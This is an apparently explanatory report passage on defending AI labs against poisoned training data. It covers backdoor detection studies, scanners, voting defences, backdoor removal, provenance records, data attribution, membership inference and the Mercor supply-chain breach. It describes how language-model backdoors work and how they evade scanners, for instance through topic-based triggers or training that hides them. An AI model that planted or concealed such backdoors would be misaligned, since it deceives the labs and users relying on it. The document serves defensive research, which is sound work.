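The lab can also run an ablation on a single source by replacing Birch's tasks with trusted ones in the second model. Both models need the rest of the lab's data, since some backdoors appear only in a mixture. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives a good idea of what such a comparison would show. It compared about 800 backdoored models with matching models, one for each recipe, trained without the poisoned examples. Average scores on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods,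 where some scores moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers hostile raised it.

Ordinary benchmarks could therefore miss the backdoor, and a lab that looked only for falling scores could mistake one of the warning signs for an improvement. The lab would learn more by putting phrases typical of Birch's tasks into unrelated prompts and checking whether only the model trained on Birch's data reacts to them.

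Repeating this for every source takes a lot of compute, because a lab with 16 sources would need 16 extra training runs. If the lab already knew of a bad behaviour and one source was responsible, it could find that source in four runs by training on half the sources, checking for the behaviour, and halving the remaining candidates each time. But if the behaviour needs both one vendor's poisoned data and another's clean tasks, it might not appear in either half when the two are separated. Most labs would run these comparisons on small models or use the influence estimates covered in the next section, which take less compute.

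### Separate models that vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They divided a training set into separate parts, trained one model on each and took the answer most of the models gave. A fixed rule assigned each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

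Suppose 21 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 15 to 6 that an appeal letter is ready to send. An attacker who corrupts one part can change one yes to a no, which narrows the gap by two. Corrupting four parts makes the vote 11 to 10, which leaves the answer unchanged, but corrupting a fifth makes it 10 to 11 and reverses the answer. In general, the number of corrupted parts the answer can withstand is half the gap between the two leading options, rounded down, with a small adjustment when a tie is possible. Here that is (15 - 6)/2 = 4.5, which rounds down to four.

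The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, even if no reader could recognise them. But if the lab assigns examples to parts by their content, one contributor's 500 poisoned examples would probably reach all 21 parts, and the guarantee would not cover them. The lab could instead assign each contributor, or each vendor, to a single part. The vote above would then withstand any four corrupt sources, provided that none of them posed as several.

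The method did much better on easy problems than on hard ones. On a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the equivalent number was only nine. The conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) may explain this gap. It holds that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. Harder tasks need more examples per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. With 500,000 examples and a task that takes 25,000 to learn, N/n is only 20. If the conjecture is right, no method can improve on voting's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

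This method is poorly suited to large language models. All 21 models have to run for every answer, so each answer takes about 21 times as much compute. Good appeal letters are almost never identical, so there is no majority letter, and voting word by word would require running the models in sync. Each model would also train on only about 95 of Birch's 2,000 tasks. And if all 21 started from the same pretrained model, a backdoor already in that model could change every vote.

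Voting is more practical for a reward model, which only has to choose between two answers. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. Every model saw all the images but only the labels for its own part of the data, and the guarantee for the photographs rose from nine changes to more than 300. A lab that writes its own pairs of answers and buys only the ratings faces a similar risk, since the seller can change the ratings but not the answers. But the tests covered only image classifiers, so the lab would have to measure how much accuracy its reward models lose.

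### Scanning the finished model

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began TrojAI, which was the largest effort to find backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's 19,264 test models, which were built for tasks such as recognising street signs and detecting malware. About half of them had backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

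Most of the results are AUC scores, which give the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters were fast but got worse as models grew. Detectors that searched for an input that would trigger the backdoor did better on large models but needed far more computing.

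Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the main language-model round, but that test set had only 12 models, and every backdoor in it worked more than 95% of the time. On models with weaker backdoors, these teams' detectors had widely varying scores, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the typical detector lost less than 0.05. The language-model result is still a concern for a data buyer, because an attacker who only supplies examples can't adjust the training until the backdoor works perfectly.

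One of the winning detectors, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a sentence and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to everything that follows. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT relies on the backdoor producing the same text every time, such as a fixed malicious command, so it would miss one that writes a different bad appeal for each patient.

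False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look like planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest language models "present an unsolved security challenge".

Newer scanners have made some kinds of backdoor easier to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced one in February. According to The Hacker News (2026), it extracts text that the model memorised in training, isolates suspicious phrases and ranks them by three signs of a backdoor. The scanner doesn't need advance knowledge of the trigger, but it does need the model's files, so a lab can scan its own model but a customer who rents access to one can't.

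According to Matsuoka, Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors gave a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model with a backdoor set off by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt had any connection to the backdoor.

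Hughes and colleagues searched their models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, more directly. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random word fragments and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The real trigger produced the bad behaviour most often in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and ranked in the top three in 17. Some of those first places mean little, as with one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, where 97% of the random fragments also made it label those requests safe.

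Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender has the model but not its training data. A lab that bought the data has an advantage because it can build its list of possible triggers from phrases in each delivery. That list should include most fixed triggers, but it could miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style.

Backdoors are harder to find for testers who can only send prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed six fine-tuned models' answers back to them as new prompts. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the tester repeated one prompt. At the higher rate, a tester would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. Clean models gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, so a clean model would have about a 21% chance of giving at least one over 137 rounds. The detection rates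 are averages, and for one of the six models neither method found anything.

A lab can also compare a suspect model's parameters with those of clean models it has trained itself, but it has to train them all the same way. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each batch of examples moves the parameters. Correcting for the overall size of the parameter changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test. The models were small, and the margin between clean and backdoored ones shrank in other model families.

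### Retraining on trusted data

When a scan finds a backdoor, the lab can train the model further on data it trusts, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened a backdoor slowly and at an unpredictable speed. Matsuoka concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably clean a model, but that more specialised methods can help. One of these, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the researchers did not supply the trigger.

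Trying to remove a backdoor can make things worse. Reese and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which training against bad behaviour taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues instead removed half of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. This cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. Removing 90% of a model reduced its general knowledge to the level of guessing, while backdoors that made answers hostile worked more often.

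A TrojAI team had more success by training a model on clean examples with random labels until it lost both the backdoor and its original skill. The team then retaught the skill with a small set of correct examples. This method suits a model with a single task, but a chatbot would have to relearn thousands of skills, and the lab may not have trusted data for all of them.

Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because part of it may remain after any of these repairs. Going back to an earlier version of the model is still the dependable remedy. A lab can make this easier by adding purchased data in stages, saving the model before each stage, and leaving its most trusted data until last.

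### Which defences to combine

The defences are stronger together because each can reduce the number of poisoned examples that reach the model. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts and the lab accepts 50 examples from each, or 500 in total. If identity checks remove half the accounts, and a filter as good as the best one in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* catches 38% of the remaining examples, about 155 get through. That is fewer than the attacks in the previous section used to poison agents and maths training, though it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

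A small buyer, such as a company fine-tuning an open model on 2,000 purchased demonstrations, can get most of the benefit cheaply. One person can read all 2,000 in about a month, at five minutes each. Capping each contributor at 50 demonstrations requires at least 40 contributors. Most vendors could find that many for general work, though it may be difficult in a narrow specialty. Voting isn't worth the cost for a buyer this small, but the buyer should strip out vendor-specific formatting, train a second copy without the purchased data and run a public scanner on the result. Scanners are most useful to buyers like this one, because researchers have tested them mainly on small open models.

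A large lab can't read all its training data, so it should put more effort into keeping its sources separate. The evidence best supports fixed caps on how much data each person can contribute across all vendors, at least two independent sources for any skill the model must keep, and saved versions of the model from before each large purchase. A large lab also has the resources to leave out groups of sources in small training runs and to have several reward models vote. It should also scan the finished model for backdoors, using phrases from the purchased data as candidate triggers, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model much larger than those in the published tests has no backdoor.

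Both kinds of buyer should also limit what the model can do. A billing assistant that can send letters only to insurers on an approved list can't email a patient's records to a stranger, whatever its training data contained.

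## Tracing examples to sources and behaviour to examples

Suppose the lab trains on Birch's tasks and its billing assistant starts citing an insurance rule that does not exist. The lab wants to know which examples taught the model this rule and who wrote them. It can use statistical methods to narrow down the examples, though with a lot of error, but it can find out who wrote them only from records kept at the time.

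### What to record about each example

A provenance record is most useful when every example has its own. The record for one of Birch's tasks might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Birch task 417, version 3 |
| Contributor | Worker 88, who last passed an identity check on 2 March |
| Companies involved | Birch, no subcontractor |
| Dates | Written 3 March, edited 5 and 6 March, delivered 20 March |
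| Source material | Invented letter, no real documents |
| Tools | Spellchecker only |
| Rights | Signed transfer form, any training use, no expiry date |
| Edits | Worker 12 rewrote the instruction, worker 35 tightened the grader |
| Related examples | None at delivery |
| Hash | A 64-character code computed from the file |
| Training runs | Added by the lab |

Without the last entry, the lab can't tell which of its released models learned from a bad task. Birch can keep worker 88's real name in a separate file and disclose it only in a dispute, so that someone who steals the lab's records doesn't also get the workers' names.

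The entries for source material and tools matter most when something goes wrong, but they are the least reliable because they depend on what worker 88 chose to report.

### Hashes and signed manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, the most common method, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one digit in the file produces a very different code, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

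A manifest lists every file in a delivery with its hash. Birch signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number, and the lab checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters a task on the lab's server in June, its hash will no longer match the manifest. An intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would fail unless the intruder had also stolen Birch's private key.

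This reveals only changes made after Birch signed. If an employee alters 200 tasks the night before delivery, Birch will sign the altered versions. To guard against this, Birch can compute a hash whenever a contributor submits or edits a task, and send the hashes to the lab the same day. The lab learns nothing about the drafts from the hashes. If a dispute arises, Birch can hand over the drafts, and the lab can check them against the hashes to confirm that they existed in March.

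The hashes can also form a chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The lab should keep its own copy of the latest hash, because a vendor with the only copy of the chain could change an entry and rebuild the later ones without the lab noticing.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds Birch's key approved these exact files, but not that Birch was honest or careful. If worker 88 pasted in a chatbot's answer and ticked "spellchecker only", Birch will sign the false record and the signature will be valid.

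### Where a task's origin gets lost

Task 417 concerns an insurer's refusal to pay for a knee operation. Three people worked on it, but Birch's database may have only one column for the author. If so, Birch has to either keep worker 88's number, which hides the two editors, or replace it with the number of whoever saved the file last. W3C, the standards body for the web, has published a general model for describing provenance and warns that an item's origins are hard to state precisely when the item keeps changing. A common solution is to treat each version as a separate item linked to the previous one.

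When the task reaches the lab, an engineer converts it to the lab's own format. This changes the file but not the words, so the file's hash no longer matches Birch's manifest. The lab needs to keep the original and record that the new file came from it. If a model then rewrites the task into three variants, the lab needs to record where each variant came from too.

Next, the lab merges Birch's tasks with billing tasks from a second vendor, which also has a worker 88. If the merged table drops the vendors' names, the two workers' tasks will appear to come from the same person.

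The most serious loss can happen when the lab removes duplicates. Suppose the second vendor supplied almost the same letter with "hip" in place of "knee". The software keeps the second vendor's letter, perhaps because it comes first in the file, and deletes Birch's version along with its record. Months later, the lab learns that Birch's worker 88 copied letters from a hospital. It searches for that person's work but doesn't find this letter, even though a near copy is still in the training data under the other vendor's name. The lab can prevent this by attaching the records of all deleted copies to the copy it keeps.

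A lab can test its records by picking 20 examples at random from a finished training set and trying to trace each to a contributor. If three can't be traced, the share of untraceable examples in the full set could be from about 3% to 38%, so checking more examples would be worthwhile.

### Standards for provenance records

Two sets of published standards and one piece of government guidance cover parts of this job. The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, wrote standards for describing a whole dataset. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. These descriptions would help the lab compare two vendors' deliveries before buying, but they describe each delivery as a whole, so the lab couldn't use them to find out who wrote task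 417.

There is little evidence that companies use these standards. IBM, which helped to write them, had its own dataset developers and researchers try them out. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports faster reviews of new datasets but gives no figures, and IBM had changed its technology and processes at the same time. The most useful result may be IBM's recommendation to ask which tool a supplier had used to protect privacy instead of whether the data was anonymised, which takes legal knowledge to answer correctly.

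The standards organisation OASIS set up a committee to turn this work into a formal technical standard, with support from Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and others (OASIS, 2025). In May 2026 the committee approved a draft for public review with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026).

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more detailed and far more common. It is a machine-readable file that accompanies a dataset. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, licence, creator, publication date and a few other basics. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, added a way to describe who or what produced each part of a dataset, down to the person who wrote a single label. The lab needs that level of detail, but it is optional. Hashes are also optional, although MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets that have several versions.

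MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant files, and the Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, counted more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. But a hosting site can generate a basic Croissant file automatically from a dataset's existing description, so a file can be valid even if nobody knows who wrote the examples. The Open Data Institute also names Encord and HumanSignal, two companies that make data-labelling software, as new adopters. No lab seems to have said that it requires Croissant files from its vendors.

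Other evidence suggests that people rarely record where data came from. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and found that only 308 (8%) directly named their datasets. They identified 2,406 datasets by also reading the descriptions of the underlying models, but could trace only 68 chains in which one dataset derived from another. These were public projects, and a large lab's private records may be better.

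The government guidance deals mainly with tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, among others, recommends hashes, a signed record that nobody can rewrite, and a signature from each person who revises the data. These recommendations explicitly cover fine-tuning data. If the database fails its check just before a training run, the lab should stop the run and audit the data. The recommendations are voluntary and aimed mainly at the defence sector.

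One of the NSA's recommendations is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but the findings of Souly, Clarke and their colleagues on dilution now make this advice look doubtful.

A lab could sensibly combine the Alliance's fields for comparing deliveries, Croissant's optional fields for individual examples and NSA's signatures for every change. Even together, they would not show which examples taught the model its imaginary insurance rule.

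### The effect of leaving one example out

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a particular behaviour. It starts from a query, which is a prompt and the answer the lab wants to explain. The model's loss on the query is a number that gets lower as the model assigns that answer a higher probability.

The most direct measure is the leave-one-out effect. The lab trains one model on all the data and another without example z, then subtracts the first model's loss on the query from the second's. A positive result means the answer became less likely without z, so z had supported it.

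Measuring this for each of Birch's 2,000 tasks would take at least 2,000 extra training runs. One run per task wouldn't be enough, because two runs on identical data differ slightly by chance, and a single example's effect is often smaller than that difference.

The measure can also miss poisoned examples. Suppose a backdoor needs 200 examples to work and an attacker has planted 500. Removing any one leaves 499, so the backdoor survives and every poisoned example has a leave-one-out effect of about zero. The lab would have to remove more than 300 of them together to see a change.

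### The influence approximation

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. They come from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. The effect on a query's loss of giving example z slightly more weight in training is approximately

-∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's loss on the training example and L(q) is its loss on the query. ∇ is the gradient, a list that gives, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the gradient of the total training loss changes as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

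The formula relies on the examples' pulls on the parameters cancelling out at the end of training. Extra weight on z adds a pull, and the parameters move until the pulls cancel again. The term -H⁻¹∇L(z) gives the direction and size of that movement per unit of extra weight, and multiplying it by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. A negative result means that more weight on z would make the answer more likely. Some researchers leave out the minus sign so that a high score marks a helpful example.

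For example, suppose a model has a single parameter and outputs that number whenever someone asks how many days an insurer will take to reply. It learns from three replies that took 2, 4 and 9 days, and its loss on each is half the squared error. The total loss is lowest when the parameter is 5, the average.

Let z be the 9-day reply and let the query be a new case in which the insurer took 8 days. The gradient for z is 5 - 9 = -4, and for the query it is 5 - 8 = -3. Each of the three examples adds 1 to H, so H is 3 and its inverse is 1/3. The formula gives -(-3) × 1/3 × (-4) = -4, so the query's loss should fall by 4 for each unit of extra weight on z.

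For a small change, the estimate is accurate. Raising the weight of z from 1 to 1.1 should reduce the loss by 0.4, and retraining reduces it by 0.38. Removing z altogether means lowering its weight by 1, which should raise the loss by 4. When the model is retrained without z, its answer falls to 3 days and the loss rises from 4.5 to 12.5, twice the predicted increase. The prediction is poor because z was a third of the data. In a simple model with 2,000 examples, removing one would be a small change and the estimate would be close.

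The formula can be wrong for language models, even for small changes, because training usually stops before the examples' pulls on the model cancel exactly, and because the loss can curve sharply.

### Making the calculation affordable

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 billion billion entries, too many to store. A method called EK-FAC replaces H with a much simpler table for each layer of the model. Anthropic's researchers used EK-FAC in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters, and *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes using it to find toxic examples and suppress their effect during training.

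Gradient-similarity methods drop H and compare the two gradients directly. If they point in the same direction, a training step on z also lowers the loss on the query. Some methods, such as TracIn, add up the comparisons from several points in training, because an example may have mattered early but not at the end.

The gradients also take up a lot of space. At two bytes a number, one gradient from the 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 gigabytes, and gradients for 500,000 examples would fill 8 million gigabytes. TRAK, a method from 2023, shrinks them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that TRAK first treats the trained model as if it were linear near its final parameters. It then reduces each gradient to a much shorter list by random projection, which mixes the numbers in a way that roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. It estimates influence from the short lists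 and averages the results over a few trained models. If each list had 4,096 numbers of four bytes, all 500,000 lists would fit in about 8 gigabytes.

Even then, the lab has to run the model forwards and backwards once on every example to get the gradients, which takes about as much compute as one training pass through the data. That is a manageable amount for a fine-tuning set but a very large one for pretraining data.

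Text matching takes even less computing power. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research lab, released OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of its own open models for passages that match an answer word for word. It searches trillions of word fragments, usually in a few seconds. If the billing assistant repeats an odd phrase from one of Birch's letters, a search like this will find the letter. But a match doesn't prove that the letter caused the answer, since the model could have learned the phrase elsewhere. A search would also miss subliminal learning, because the examples contain no words to match.

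### How well the estimates match retraining

TRAK does about as well as datamodels, a method that needs much more compute, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Datamodels trains many models on random parts of the data, then fits an equation that predicts a model's result on a query based on which examples it was trained on. The comparison is encouraging, but much of the early testing was on image classifiers and fairly small language models.

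Results are weaker for larger language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed the examples or changed their weight. Tests by full retraining also tend to be small because of the cost. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its method by retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but only for four generated texts.

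Methods sometimes disagree because they estimate different things, so two methods can both be right and still rank examples differently. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model simple enough to calculate the true effects almost exactly. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings, even without any approximation. The ranking from the inverse Hessian had almost no relation to the one from a single training step, which is what gradient similarity measures.

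The choice of query matters too. To find out why the assistant sends records to a stranger, the lab could measure the loss on the whole reply, but that may mostly reflect the reply's polite opening. A better measure is how much more likely the model is to write the stranger's address than the insurer's. Li and colleagues found that measures closer to the behaviour being studied could identify relevant examples that the usual loss did not reveal.

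The best recent result comes from MAGIC, a method Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025. It works backwards through every step of the actual training run. It predicted the effect of dropping small random parts of the data almost perfectly, including when they fine-tuned a small language model. But it has to repeat that work for each query, and it needs a training run that the lab can reproduce exactly. A lab could do this for one serious incident but not for thousands of routine questions.

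### Finding planted examples

The clearest tests use examples that researchers planted themselves, because the researchers know the right answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model made-up facts, such as an invented function that always returns the same value. They then asked the model about each fact in a new way and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught the model that fact.

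When one document taught each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them among its top 50. The same change lowered EK-FAC's score from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that looked like the question but contained no answer reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. An attacker who plants hundreds of similar examples among ordinary tasks creates both conditions.

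A simple word search called BM25, which gives more weight to rare words, did well throughout. The invented functions had unique names, which were easy for the search to match. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase also gives the search specific words to match, but one triggered by a topic or a writing style might not.

Yu and colleagues also found why the other methods failed. In the usual loss, a word's gradient is multiplied by 1 - p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A model that has learned a fact well might give the crucial word a probability of 99%, which shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of its size, so the ordinary words around it outweigh it. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Across several methods, this raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage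 points. In one case, plain gradient similarity went from finding 1% of them to finding all of them. The change also helped on an older test with real facts, so the benefit is probably not limited to invented ones.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested tracing methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which were poisoned with a two-letter trigger that changed the tone of the answer. Methods that compare gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. A method that uses the model's internal activity found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, but Yu and colleagues got poor results from a simpler method of that kind.

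All these tests start with a known bad answer. A lab that has never seen its model's backdoor triggered has no such answer to trace. Labs can therefore use attribution to investigate an incident, but not to screen data when it is delivered.

### Adding up influence by source

Once every example has a score and a reliable record, the lab can add up the scores for each vendor. Suppose the lab uses the version without the minus sign to trace the imaginary insurance rule. The scores for Birch's 2,000 tasks total 6, and those for another vendor's 40,000 examples total 8. The other vendor contributed more overall, but Birch's average score is 15 times as high, so the lab should read Birch's highest-scoring tasks first.

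Totals can mislead when a vendor's examples have opposing effects. If 100 of Birch's tasks strongly supported the rule and the rest weakly contradicted it, the total could be close to zero. Adding also assumes that the examples' effects are independent, which is false for the 500 poisoned examples above. If a decision such as dropping a vendor depends on the result, the lab should confirm it by retraining without that vendor's data.

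### Paying contributors by Shapley value

Some researchers have proposed using attribution to decide how much to pay for data. They usually base the payment on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in 2019. A source's Shapley value is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the sources could join.

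Suppose Alder, Birch and a third vendor, Cedar, supply data for the billing assistant. Alder's data alone raises the model's score on a private test by 12 points, and so does Birch's. Because their data largely overlaps, the two together raise it by only 14. Cedar's data covers something different and always adds 3 points. All three together add 17.

| Order of joining | Alder adds | Birch adds | Cedar adds |
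|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Alder, Cedar, Birch | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Birch, Alder, Cedar | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Birch, Cedar, Alder | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Cedar, Alder, Birch | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Cedar, Birch, Alder | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the lab had set aside $1.7 million, Alder and Birch would get $700,000 each and Cedar $300,000. If the lab used leave-one-out effects instead, Cedar would earn the most, because removing it lowers the score by 3 points, while removing either Alder or Birch lowers it by only 2. These effects add up to 7 points, so 10 of the 17 points would be credited to nobody.

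Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the total, two sources that contribute equally get equal pay, and a source that never adds anything gets nothing. But this method rewards copying. If Alder sold a second copy of its data through another company, the two copies would together earn about $867,000, and Birch's share would fall to about $533,000 even though Birch had done nothing different. The lab would need good ownership records and a search for duplicates before it paid anyone this way.

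The number of training runs is another obstacle. Three sources require eight versions of the model, counting the one with no purchased data, and 16 sources require 65,536. Labs could sample some of the orders or estimate the values from gradients during a single training run, as Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, but payments would then depend on how good the estimates are. Even with full retraining, Cedar's 3 points are within the margin of error for a test of 480 tasks, so its whole $300,000 could be due to chance.

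The results also depend on the test and the attribution method. Data that prevents a rare disaster may add nothing to an average score. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim. A contract that ties pay to influence should therefore specify the method and who chooses the test before anyone sees the results. No major lab appears to have announced that it pays data contributors by Shapley value. For most purchases, a fixed price with a bonus for passing the lab's checks is simpler and harder to dispute.

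### What an outside licensor can test

A publisher that suspects a lab of training on its archive without a licence can only test the model. The publisher has none of the lab's records, and the summaries that disclosure laws require are usually too general to show whether the lab used the archive.

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower if the text was in the training data. It works badly on pretraining data. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested several such methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and most of the methods did barely better than guessing. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues tried a much stronger attack that compares the model with many others trained for the purpose, but its AUC still stayed below 0.7 in practical settings (guessing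 would give 0.5). Fine-tuning data is usually easier to detect, because there is less of it and the model may be trained on it several times.

Some earlier successes were not real, because researchers had often compared old articles from a model's training data with newer ones published too late to be in it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple programs with no access to the model could separate the two groups better than the published attacks, for instance by checking dates.

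Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues developed for language models in 2024, makes weak membership tests more useful by combining several of them over many documents from one source. The publisher needs a second set of similar documents that it has never released. Suppose it forms 1,000 pairs of one published and one unpublished article, and the combined tests score the published one as more likely to be training data in 550 of them. If the model had trained on neither set, a result at least that high would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Maini and colleagues correctly identified the training data in their experiments on parts of a large public dataset, with no false positives.

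That calculation is valid only if the two sets are alike in every other way. Unpublished articles may be drafts that an editor rejected, and a model might predict the polished ones better even if it hadn't trained on any of them. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this problem undermines most attempts to prove that a model trained on someone's data. Measuring how often a test gives false alarms requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it hadn't trained on the data.

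They consider planted markers a sounder approach if the owner chooses them at random. A publisher can generate 1,000 random strings, hide one in its archive and keep the other 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the archive has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the hidden string as the most familiar. The publisher knows this error rate in advance because it made the random choice itself.

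Making the model remember the marker is harder. In 2024, Meeus and colleagues planted invented sentences in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times left no detectable trace, and longer ones repeated 1,000 times were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. Larger models memorise more, but a lab that removes duplicates would delete most of the copies, and its filters for poisoned data might flag the rest.

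Small random choices spread over many articles are harder to notice. In each of 200 articles, the publisher could toss a coin to choose between two equally good words, such as "begin" and "start". If a model gives the published word the higher probability in 125 of the 200, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is less than one in 3,000. Removing duplicates wouldn't affect these markers, but a lab that rewrites its data would erase many of them. A single small change in each article may also have too little effect on the model to detect.

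Most of these tests require the probabilities that the model gives to each word, which many commercial services don't reveal. A licensor that has a contract with the lab can ask for them under its audit right. It can also toss a new set of coins for each customer, so that each gets a different version of the archive. If a model from a lab that never bought the archive then gives higher probabilities to one customer's version, the licensor has good evidence of whose copy leaked.

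## Responding when a vendor is breached

A lab needs its provenance records most urgently when an outsider breaks into a vendor's systems. The best-documented case is the March 2026 breach at Mercor, whose customers then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### How the intruder got into Mercor

According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attack began when a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The group used it to steal the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models from different companies. TeamPCP then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public site where Python programmers get their packages.

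LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran its hidden code when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud account keys and database credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for only about 40 minutes, but stolen keys work until someone cancels them. Mercor told affected workers in a letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. A company that waited a day before installing any new version of LiteLLM would have avoided both malicious ones, though this rule would also delay urgent security fixes.

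### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor had publicly confirmed the breach by 1 April. According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks cyberattacks, it was the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

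Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures all come from the gang, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported that the gang claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes". The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found that 4 terabytes were exposed, but Mercor's public statements give no total. Lawsuits repeat the 4-terabyte figure but don't confirm it.

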